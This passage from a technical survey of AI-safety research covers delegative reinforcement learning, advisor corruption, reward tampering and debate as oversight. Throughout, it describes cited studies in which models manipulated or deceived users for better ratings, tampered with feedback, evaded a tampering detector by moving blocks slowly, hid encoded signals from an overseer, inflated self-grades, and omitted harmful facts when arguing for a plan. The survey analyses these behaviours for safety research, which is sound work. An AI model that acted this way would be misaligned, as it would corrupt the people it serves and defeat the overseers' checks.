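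Designers can also set η and let the agent choose its own ratio. In the workshop, raising the ratio by one means running fast on another 1% of rounds, which adds 0.004 to the average reward, so the agent should depart from the advisor's habits only if η is below 0.004. With γ = 0.999, each use of b loses about 0.6 in expected future reward, and the advisor's use of b loses about 0.006 a round. If the designers set η to this loss per round, the agent copies its advisor. With a horizon of only 100 rounds, the loss is about 0.0006 a round. With η set to that, the agent runs the machine fast all the time, which is also the best policy by R at that horizon.

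A cap on the time spent in each state is safer than a cap on each action. An agent that doubled the advisor's probability of every correct step in building the ten-part device would be 1,024 times as likely as the advisor to finish it in one attempt. If the designers instead limit the agent's share of time in every state to five times the advisor's, that limit also applies to the state in which the device is complete, however many steps lead there.

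Quantilal control requires much less agreement between R and W than sanity does. Suppose W measures what people want, on the same scale as R, and let the penalty be the amount by which R overrates each state. If η is the average penalty under the advisor's policy, then the agent's worst-case value is a lower bound on the W it achieves. R and W can disagree about anything, including what is ruinous, as long as the designers know η or an upper bound on it.

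However, the bound can be too low to be useful. In the town with the paperclip plant, the advisor never converts, so a quantilal agent never converts either, no matter how high the reward for it under R. But the advisor's average reward per round is 0.2 higher under R than under W, because the advisor clips on a fifth of rounds and clipping earns nothing under W. With η = 0.2, the best worst-case value is 0, and the agent can reach it by clipping on every round. The town survives, but the agent might again look after no one.

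The limit also works only if the advisor rarely takes dangerous actions. If the advisor deliberately smashed the machine on 10% of rounds, a limit of five times that rate would not protect the machine.

This version doesn't yet replace delegation because it assumes the agent knows the world and the baseline from the start. Kosoy planned to combine the two, so that the agent would learn the advisor's policy as it went along and the advisor would no longer have to be sane. The regret bound would then compare the agent with the best policy under the quantilal limit instead of the best policy overall, and would include a term proportional to how often the advisor falls into traps.

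## An advisor whom the agent can corrupt

The advisors so far have had fixed habits and preferences that the agent could not change. In this section's example, the agent is a personal assistant, and its advisor is its user, who also rates every round. Each round, either the assistant or the user chooses between two actions, serving and coaching. Serving earns a rating of 0.7. Coaching puts the user through a short course on what to expect from an assistant, and the user then rates every later round 1. The course makes the user easy to please, so the later ratings no longer depend on the service. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives a similar example of an assistant that learns to change its user's preferences because a contented user gives higher ratings.

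In Kosoy's model, the advisor's action probabilities depend only on the state, so a change in the advisor is a change of state. Coaching the user leads to a corrupt state, and so does deceiving an advisor, drugging one or replacing one with an impostor. The agent also enters a corrupt state if it seizes the reward channel and writes its own ratings.

The recorded reward doesn't reveal them. In the earlier examples, a trap lowered the reward, but here the rating rises from 0.7 to 1, so an agent that trusted it would see only an improvement.

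### Four conditions on the advisor

Kosoy dealt with corruption in the October 2017 post that introduced the delegation routine. Definition 4 of that post divides the states into a set U of uncorrupt states and the rest. An advisor is locally ε-sane if the starting state is in U and four conditions hold in every state s in U:

1. If υ(a | s) > 0, every state that can follow action a is in U. The advisor never does anything that might lead to corruption.
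2. The advisor's support lies inside A₀(s). The advisor never gives up long-run value.
3. Some action in A₁(s) has probability greater than ε. The advisor takes a nearly best action now and then.
4. Some action a in A₂(s) has P(U | s, a) = 1. There is a nearly best action that is certain not to lead to corruption.

A₁(s) contains the actions in A₀(s) that also lose no finite amount of reward, to leading order. A₂(s) is narrower because it also accounts for when the reward arrives. An action that delivers the same total reward one round later lowers the value by about (1−γ)², which is enough to exclude it from A₂ but not from A₁.

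Conditions 2 and 3 are the two clauses of sanity, restricted to uncorrupt states. In a corrupt state the advisor may do anything.

Condition 4 requires that the agent can do as well as possible without corrupting anyone. If the assistant's reward were the recorded rating, the condition would fail, because coaching would be the only optimal action. A hypothesis in which the coached state is corrupt must therefore assign that state a lower reward than the user's rating. This is why each hypothesis k has its own reward function Rₖ as well as its own set Uₖ.

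Corollary 2 of the post covers any finite list of such hypotheses in which every advisor is locally ε-sane. If the current situation is uncorrupt under two hypotheses, both must also assign it the same reward. Some policy then has regret of order (1−γ)^(1/4) under every hypothesis on the list, the same rate as without corruption.

The assistant's hypotheses can disagree about the reward after coaching if the coached user is corrupt under one of them. They must agree about the value of an ordinary round of service, so Corollary 2 does not cover an agent that has to learn the reward from its advisor. That case belongs with systems that take the advisor as the standard.

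### Turning corrupt states into dead ends

The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the designers replace all corrupt states with a single inescapable state whose reward is 0, then run the usual algorithm on the altered hypotheses.

Condition 4 ensures that a near-optimal policy can avoid the corrupt states, so replacing them lowers the best attainable utility by at most an amount proportional to 1−γ. Conditions 1 to 3 make the advisor ε-sane in the altered world, where corruption is one more trap. The hypotheses agree about uncorrupt states, so they share one reward function after the change, as the original theorem requires. The agent gets at least as much reward in the real world as in the altered one, because the change only replaced some rewards with 0.

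Condition 1 is enough to keep the agent out of corrupt states, because the agent stays within the advisor's support as long as it has not ruled out the true hypothesis. As with attainable W in the town, this holds even if R is wrong, provided the list includes a correct description of the advisor.

MIRI reported that Kosoy left the corruption result out of the 2019 paper to save space. MIRI summarized the result as saying that, given certain assumptions, the agent "will never have its reward or advice channel tampered with". "Never" is slightly too strong, because the agent can still discard the true hypothesis, and that risk approaches zero only as the horizon grows.

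### Thirty refusals and one mistake

Suppose the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses and ε = 0.1. Under "genuine gain", the course teaches the user to get more out of the assistant, and every later round really is worth 1. Each round of delay loses 0.3, so coaching is the only nearly best action, and by condition 3 the user chooses it with probability above 0.1. Under "corruption", coaching leads to a corrupt state, so by condition 1 the user never chooses it.

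When the assistant draws the corruption hypothesis, it serves without asking, because the user might choose to serve under either hypothesis (assuming the user does not always choose coaching under "genuine gain"). When it draws genuine gain, it proposes coaching. The user would never choose coaching under the corruption hypothesis, so the assistant delegates.

Each time the user then chooses serving, the odds of genuine gain fall by at least a tenth. After 30 delegations without any coaching, the odds are at most 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, a probability of about 4%. With a discarding threshold of 5%, the assistant would drop the hypothesis after at most 28 delegations and then serve forever. The delegations lose no reward, since the user's choice also earns 0.7 each time.

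If the course were a gain, the user would choose it within ten delegations on average. The chance that the user would still decline 28 times is at most about 5%, and the assistant would then earn 0.7 forever instead of 1.

Suppose that corruption is the true hypothesis, but the user selects the course by mistake on the 20th delegation. By then, the assistant's probability for genuine gain has fallen to about 12%. This choice had zero probability under the corruption hypothesis, so the assistant rules out corruption and becomes certain of genuine gain. The mistake also corrupts the user, so every round from then on brings a rating of 1. Genuine gain predicts the same ratings, so the assistant never discovers the error. If the effect of the course wore off after 50 rounds, the assistant would coach the user again without asking.

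If the user makes this mistake on 1% of delegated rounds, the chance of at least one mistake in 28 delegations is about 25%. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 3%. At that lower rate, a user who made every choice alone for 1,000 rounds would have about a 63% chance of making the mistake, so an assistant that soon stops asking also protects the user from their own mistakes.

The designers could add a third hypothesis, in which coaching corrupts the user, who sometimes chooses it by mistake. But the check accepts any positive probability, so the assistant would also need a cut-off between the rate of mistakes and the rate of good choices. Kosoy suggested a similar cut-off for an advisor who rarely takes dangerous actions.

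### Do real people meet the conditions?

Condition 1 is the hardest to believe. People click on fraudulent links, hand over passwords and take up habits that change what they want. Corruption can also happen through no fault of the advisor. If a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over the user's account in each round, whatever anyone does, then every action might lead out of U, so conditions 1 and 4 both fail in every state.

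Kosoy conceded in the post that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, published a month later, allows a small chance of entering corrupt states, but only until the agent reaches safety. A user who could still make a mistake after that would not meet this condition.

Condition 2 fails if the user might cancel the service permanently while in a bad mood. Condition 3 fails if a user keeps putting off a course that would help. The assistant would probably take this reluctance as a warning and lose 0.3 a round, which is a much smaller loss than corrupting someone would cause.

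Whether condition 4 holds depends on what the designers count as corruption. A good teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, and a good therapist may change what a patient wants. If the designers count every change of preference as corruption, a tutoring system may have no best action that stays inside U, but if they count none, the coached user counts as uncorrupt.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this difficulty in decision processes where an AI system can change people's preferences. It compares eight definitions of alignment for such settings and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. Local sanity doesn't resolve the difficulty, because it takes the boundary of U as given.

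### Gradual drift

A sharp boundary may not exist. Suppose the course consists of 100 small lessons, each making the user slightly easier to please, and the user takes a lesson in 1% of rounds out of curiosity.

If only a user who has taken all 100 lessons is corrupt, then a user who has taken 99 is uncorrupt but might take the last one, which violates condition 1. Counting that user as corrupt too creates the same problem for a user who has taken 98, and so on back to the starting state, where the user has taken none. But the starting state must be in U, so the boundary between uncorrupt and corrupt states can lie only at a point where the user would stop taking lessons.

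The agent can also speed up the drift. This user would need about 10,000 rounds to finish the course alone, but an assistant that considered the lessons harmless and useful would finish it in 100.

*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* describes a form of partial corruption for agents that don't observe the reward. The advisor's judgement may be slightly wrong in corrupt states, as long as the advisor's reluctance to enter them outweighs all the later errors. A user who takes lessons out of curiosity doesn't meet this condition, because they aren't reluctant to enter the corrupt state.

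Kosoy has also suggested limiting how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's, partly because such a limit could cover gradual changes in values. Quantilal control's limit on the time spent in each state shows how this might work. With γ = 0.999, the user acting alone would spend about 0.007% of discounted time in the fully coached state. An agent limited to five times that share would spend less than 0.04% there, compared with about 90% for an agent that gave a lesson every round.

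The limit is much less useful if the user drifts quickly. If the user took a lesson on 5% of rounds, their own share would be about 14%, and the agent's could reach 69%.

### Never visiting corrupt states

Shah and Kosoy also discussed corruption in their 2019 exchange. Kosoy argued that most intentional catastrophes come from a kind of ignorance, and that this includes reward hacking, because an agent that hacks its reward doesn't know which states are corrupt. The agent can't learn this on its own, but it can learn it from the advisor's choices, as long as those choices never lead to corruption.

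Shah found the idea reasonable but struggled to connect it to the mathematics. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject. Shah didn't see how delegative reinforcement learning could prevent it, because the agent has one reward function and can't learn a new one. The agent would avoid any region the advisor never explored, but Shah didn't consider this much progress if the guarantee required the advisor to avoid every place where reward hacking could occur.

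Kosoy replied that corruption does need a different algorithm, but that the change is trivial. The new algorithm treats corrupt states as dead ends, so it never lets the agent enter one. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which somebody has scrambled a human's brain to produce high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not.

Kosoy also guessed that the objection was about how real corruption comes in degrees and an advisor avoids it only most of the time. Shah said this was closer but not quite right, and settled on the objection that it is difficult to have the right set of hypotheses.

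If the assistant's only hypothesis were that the gain is genuine, it would coach the user in the first round without asking, just as the agent converted the town. Adding the corruption hypothesis with a prior probability of one half prevents this. But if the prior were 4% and the threshold for discarding hypotheses were 5%, the assistant would discard the corruption hypothesis before it could prevent the coaching.

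### Checking a reward from elsewhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a corrupted reward without an advisor who acts. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function Cₛ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The agent sees only the observed reward R̂, but its regret is calculated from the true reward. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

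The first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The robot can't assume that the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is true, because the opposite would produce the same observations. The assistant would face the same problem with its ratings if it had no advisor to watch.

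Everitt and colleagues then suppose that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. These assumptions may not help, even in environments without traps and with plenty of reward. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, or 0.99 with 100 states. The agent settles on a state whose observed reward best indicates a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

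Their remedy is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the reports from both states give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, the reports must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent, which observes only the reward of the state it is in, would still be unable to tell which of three pairs of rewards was the true one.

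In general, average regret goes to zero if the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of the seven reports will be correct.

Kosoy's assistant also receives decoupled feedback in this sense. When the user declines the course, they are still trustworthy, and they are giving evidence about a state in which they would no longer be trustworthy.

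The theorem about decoupled feedback assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can visit a corrupt state and come back. This assumption would fail if the course permanently corrupted the user, because the assistant could not return to an uncoached user to compare the ratings. In Kosoy's version, the agent must never enter a corrupt state, so it has to know much more about the advisor.

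Everitt and colleagues also test an agent without decoupled feedback that picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.009. The randomising agent averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold, although results varied greatly between runs. This agent first explores until it has visited every state, so it would be a bad choice for the assistant.

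### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues try to remove the incentive to corrupt the feedback. Their agent learns from approval, a score the supervisor gives to an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent maximises only the approval for the current step, so it has no reason to prepare for later steps.

On each round the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, asks the supervisor about the second, and learns only from that answer. If the first action interferes with the feedback, the benefit goes to whichever action the agent asked about.

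Suppose the supervisor's true approval is 1 for serving and 0 for coaching, and that coaching adds 5 to any score the supervisor gives that round. An agent that asked about the action it took would record 1 for serving and 5 for coaching, so it would learn to coach. Under decoupled approval, if the agent currently coaches half the time, both scores rise by 2.5 on average, to 3.5 for serving and 2.5 for coaching, which preserves the true difference of 1.

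The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. In a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, this amount then has an expected effect of exactly zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The environment stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

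| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
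| Ordinary learning from rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. Maximising only the current step accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, and decoupling reduces tampering further. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than one that had nothing to gain from it. But if tampering meant irreversibly changing a person, even tampering in 6% of episodes would be far too much. Kosoy's method is meant to prevent the first such change, whereas decoupled approval only avoids rewarding it.

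The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards, so its approval was much more reliable than a person's might be. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about those same actions.

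Coaching could easily be such an action. Suppose a coached user gives coaching a score of 5 but still gives serving a score of 1, and that the effect lasts for only one round. If the agent coaches on half of all rounds, questions about coaching score 2.5 on average, and the agent learns to coach more. If it coaches on only 10% of rounds, they score 0.5 on average, and it learns to coach less. The threshold is 20%, where coaching and serving both average 1. This agrees with their suggestion that the method may still work if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

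### Later work on language models

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained large language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An assistant that learned from the other 98% what advisors avoid could therefore be wrong about the people it can corrupt.

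*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested decoupling in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially in summarisation. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation but left some overconfidence. The paper warns that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model could inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether it is deployed.

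*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Rohin Shah as senior author, kept the short-sighted optimisation but dropped the separate question. The agent receives approval for the action it actually takes, based on how useful an overseer expects that action to be. It has no incentive to influence the rewards of later steps. In one experiment, an agent is supposed to push a single block into a hole, where a camera sees the block and ends the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block so that it could score with two, but the MONA agent did not block the camera.

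The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. The researchers designed the data so that knowing the nationality improved the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based the approval on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided, the model sent hidden signals again. Farquhar and colleagues describe this way of computing approval as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

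A MONA agent would have no reason to coach the user to get better ratings later, but it would have a reason if the coaching took effect before the user approved that same step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its current approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

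## An advisor persuaded by the agent's explanations

An agent can also mislead an advisor whose judgement is intact, by giving them true reasons for a bad decision. This could happen because of a remedy Kosoy proposed for a different problem, that the advisor has to take over a plan the agent began.

### Taking over a half-built reactor

In 2018, a commenter on Kosoy's research agenda asked why anyone should assume that an advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes an optimal one. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the agent's decision-making, including its model of the world.

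Kosoy restated the objection more precisely. A person's next action depends on what they see and on their internal state, such as the plan they are following. An advisor may therefore be sane when left alone but not when working alongside an agent. Even if the agent acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor wouldn't know the thoughts behind those actions and couldn't continue the same plan.

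Suppose an agent has spent 300 rounds building a small nuclear reactor and has disconnected one of the coolant pumps when it delegates to the advisor. An advisor who had built the reactor alone would remember why they disconnected the pump, but this one has to guess. In theory, they could infer from the 300 steps what somebody who took them was probably thinking, which is why the mathematics can often ignore internal states. Kosoy pointed out that this calculation is intractable in practice. The agent also delegates at a bad time, when it is unsure whether the advisor would take the next step.

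The commenter replied that the agent also changes the environment. An advisor who doesn't understand reactors won't act sanely once the agent has started building one, just as the advisor in the town didn't recognise the finished device.

### Writing the reasons down

Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary and record their reasoning in it, as fully as possible, before acting on a complicated plan. The diary is part of the environment, so its contents are part of the state, and adding a line is an action.

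The agent's usual check then covers explanations as well as physical actions. An advisor who would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation has zero probability of building one while the diary is blank, so the agent can't build one either. But the agent can write a line that the advisor might have written, then another, until it reaches a state in which the advisor might build. The diary then contains the reasons, so an advisor who takes over halfway can read why the pump is disconnected. Kosoy describes this agent as emulating a "best case" version of the advisor.

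The commenter thought this was essentially the same as transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from delegation itself instead of adding it by a separate technique. The designers would build the rules of the diary into the agent's hypotheses and assume that writing in it has no side effects on the world. That assumption needs care, because the advisor reads the diary and acts on it. Kosoy hoped to analyze the idea formally but gave no proof.

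The diary limits manipulation because the agent can write only what the advisor could have written. If the advisor would never forge an inspection certificate, the agent can't forge one. It also can't overwhelm the advisor with physics that they could not have produced. But it can make mistakes that the advisor might make. For example, if the advisor might misremember a safe temperature, the agent may write down the wrong figure.

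The agent can also search a very large number of possible diary entries for the most convincing one. If the advisor might write any of 100 sentences at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible ten-line entries. In the 2019 exchange with Shah, Kosoy conceded that the diary is not a sufficient defence on its own, because the agent can write down every argument the advisor could have thought of for a position and leave out all the arguments against it.

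### Three arguments for and three against

Suppose a village could build a nuclear reactor on its riverbank. R depends only on the electricity produced, while the advisor also cares whether the village stays habitable. There are true arguments on both sides. The power would be cheap, it wouldn't depend on the weather, and the village could close its coal plant. But the riverbank floods, the nearest qualified engineer lives a day away, and there is nowhere to store the spent fuel.

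The advisor starts with even odds that the plan is good. They double the odds for each argument in favour and divide them by three for each argument against. They build only if the probability that the plan is good exceeds 85%.

| Arguments in the diary | Odds that the plan is good | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for, none against | 8 to 1 | 89% | Build |
| Three for, one against | 8 to 3 | 73% | Don't build |
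| Three for, two against | 8 to 9 | 47% | Don't build |
| Three for, three against | 8 to 27 | 23% | Don't build |

If an advisor worked alone and thought of each argument with probability one half, they would write the first of these entries one time in 64. The agent can write it every time. As with the fast machine, the agent makes a rare lapse common, although here every line it writes is true.

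A more thorough advisor always thinks of all six arguments, writes them down in random order and then decides, so they would never build the reactor alone. But in one diary out of 20, the three arguments in favour happen to come first, so the agent can write those three lines without failing the check. An advisor who finds them on the page may take the entry to be complete and start building, though if they had written the lines themselves, they would have known that three arguments were still to come. As with the coolant pump, the problem is that the diary doesn't contain the thoughts its author left out. At a minimum, the state would have to record who wrote each line.

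An advisor who knows that the agent selects its arguments can be more sceptical. If the agent could find three true arguments for any plan, good or bad, then finding three is no evidence that the plan is good. The advisor's probability stays at 50%, so they refuse. But they would refuse the agent's good plans for the same reason, so clause 2 of sanity might fail.

Designers could also limit how far the agent departs from the advisor's habits, as in quantilal control. If the agent could write an entry at most five times as often as its advisor does, it would write the misleading entry no more than 7.8% of the time when the advisor writes it one time in 64. But this advisor writes the complete entry, with all six arguments, equally rarely, so the limit restricts a thorough explanation just as much. In a later proposal, Kosoy uses quantilization to protect a user from harmful questions, assuming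 that useful questions take much less optimisation to produce than malicious ones, but the corresponding assumption about explanations is false in the village.

### Adding an opponent

Kosoy's suggested remedy builds on debate, an oversight method Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. In debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In Kosoy's proposal, an agent that explains its questions to the user also writes a rebuttal of its own explanation. Kosoy thinks a Bayesian framework might justify this, because arguments are a kind of evidence and a biased set of arguments is like selective evidence.

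In the village, an opponent has to find only one of the three objections, since one is enough to keep the probability below 85%. If it finds each objection with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it misses all three in one plan out of 1,000 on average. Without an opponent, the advisor would approve every such plan. But Kosoy's sanity condition allows no exceptions, and an agent that proposed 1,000 such plans would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The agent could improve its chances by choosing plans whose drawbacks the opponent is likely to overlook.

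The opponent must also be rewarded for stopping the plan, so that it has an incentive to look for objections. An agent that wrote both sides to maximise R would write a weak refutation.

Such an opponent will attack good plans too, so even when a debate supplies the missing arguments, the advisor still has to weigh them correctly. Suppose the strengths of the arguments are reversed at a second site, so that each argument in favour triples the odds and each argument against halves them. All six give odds of 27 to 8, or 77%. This is below the 85% bar, so the advisor refuses this reactor as well as the one on the riverbank, and if it is the only best action, clause 2 fails. With a bar of 75%, the advisor would accept the better reactor and still refuse the other one, even if the opponent found only one objection to it.

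### How far people can be moved

Diary entries are a form of text-based persuasion, and AI systems are now better at that than skilled people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

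| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

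The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, and it then matched the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the volume of information, because the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This explanation may be incomplete, because by their figures the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still did as well as the constrained AI. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

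Designers could apply the same constraint to the diary by limiting the agent to the advisor's pace and length. That might remove its advantage over a human persuader, but a constrained AI still moved people by nearly ten points. Fact-checking the entry would help against false claims, but not with the flooding riverbank, because the agent doesn't mention it.

The fourth experiment comes closest to an advisor who acts, because it measured what people did with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But giving away a pound is a small decision, the participants were not responsible for anyone else, and no opponent pointed out what their chat partner had omitted.

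The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. An advisor with plenty of time to reconsider might escape most of the influence. But the agent needs the advisor's agreement only until the irreversible step, and changing their mind after the reactor has contaminated the village would not undo the damage.

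### Learning what to leave out

The persuaders in those experiments were told to persuade, but Williams and Carroll show that a language model can learn to argue selectively from feedback alone. In one of their settings, a simulated user asks a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The user then decides, and the result affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The initial model had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

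The user was another language model, and the researchers arranged for the harmful choice to lead to a good experience and higher ratings, a setup they call unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to omit information when doing so is rewarded, but not how often a real person would go along with it. Kosoy's agent doesn't learn from ratings, since its R is fixed, but it has a similar incentive in the village, where it gets electricity only if the diary convinces the advisor.

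The researchers tried to stop such behaviour by using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A reviewer of the diary could also miss slanted statements, because they are harder to catch than false ones.

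Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kosoy's diary doesn't protect against this, because the check establishes only that the advisor might have given these reasons for the plan. The agent may have chosen the plan for different reasons.

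### Does debate help the judge?

Human judges seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. About half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The consultancy group instead questioned a single adviser who defended one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

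One-sided argument may do harm that the consultancy result doesn't show. The researchers had the consultant defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so persuasion in both directions could cancel out in the average. Their experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge are consistent with this. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges prompted to start with a correct belief, and raised it from 11% to 21% among those prompted to start with a false one. An agent writing in the diary would always argue for the plan that R ranks highest, rather than alternating between sides.

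The human judges also made far too many mistakes for an advisor whose decisions are irreversible, such as one who builds the riverbank reactor after wrongly accepting it. After the debate, 42% of the judges still chose the false statement. More confident judges were right more often, but a quarter of the judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong. Confidence-weighted voting among several judges gave the best accuracy, 65.3%.

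*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of contested factual claims, including ones about COVID-19, also favours debate over consultancy. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, which is less encouraging for an advisor who starts out wrong. With debate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

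Carro and colleagues found less consistent results when models judged. Without prompted beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Designers who replaced a slow human advisor with a small model could therefore weaken the protection by adding a debate.

Training the debaters may help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a lone consultant brought no such gain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a setup much like the agent and its opponent. One model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticises it, and a third judges whether it is correct, with the verdict serving as the training reward. Training with the critic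 reduced reward hacking compared with training in which the judge saw only the solution. A modest gain in accuracy can be valuable in training, which averages over many verdicts, but an advisor may get only one chance to reject a ruinous plan.

Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer, but the question of whether a village should build a reactor doesn't have one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied subjective questions for which even the debaters had no answer key. Its main finding suggests a weakness in using one model to argue both sides. If the model considers the riverbank reactor a good idea, it will probably argue against it less persuasively than for it.

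The gap in ability between agent and advisor also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap. In all four games, success declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion requires a very capable judge, and proposes that the systems instead reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. The advisor in the village, for example, could check the flood records without assessing the whole plan, but only if somebody had first mentioned the floods.

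## Systems that take the advisor as the standard

Most of the difficulties so far come from having two objectives, R for the agent and W for the advisor. Designers can remove the difference by using the advisor as the standard for the agent. They can give the agent no reward function and let it infer W from what the advisor does, or they can compare the agent's results with the advisor's instead of with the best possible results.

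### Learning the goal from the advisor

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that starts without knowing the environment or the reward, and an advisor that knows both. Each hypothesis therefore combines an environment, a reward function and a description of the advisor. The list of hypotheses may be infinite, and the environment may respond to the whole history, not just the current state.

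To infer a goal from behaviour, the agent needs an assumption that links the two. Kosoy assumes a softmax advisor, whose choices roughly follow the Boltzmann model of random error. If an action lowers the attainable W by Δ, then

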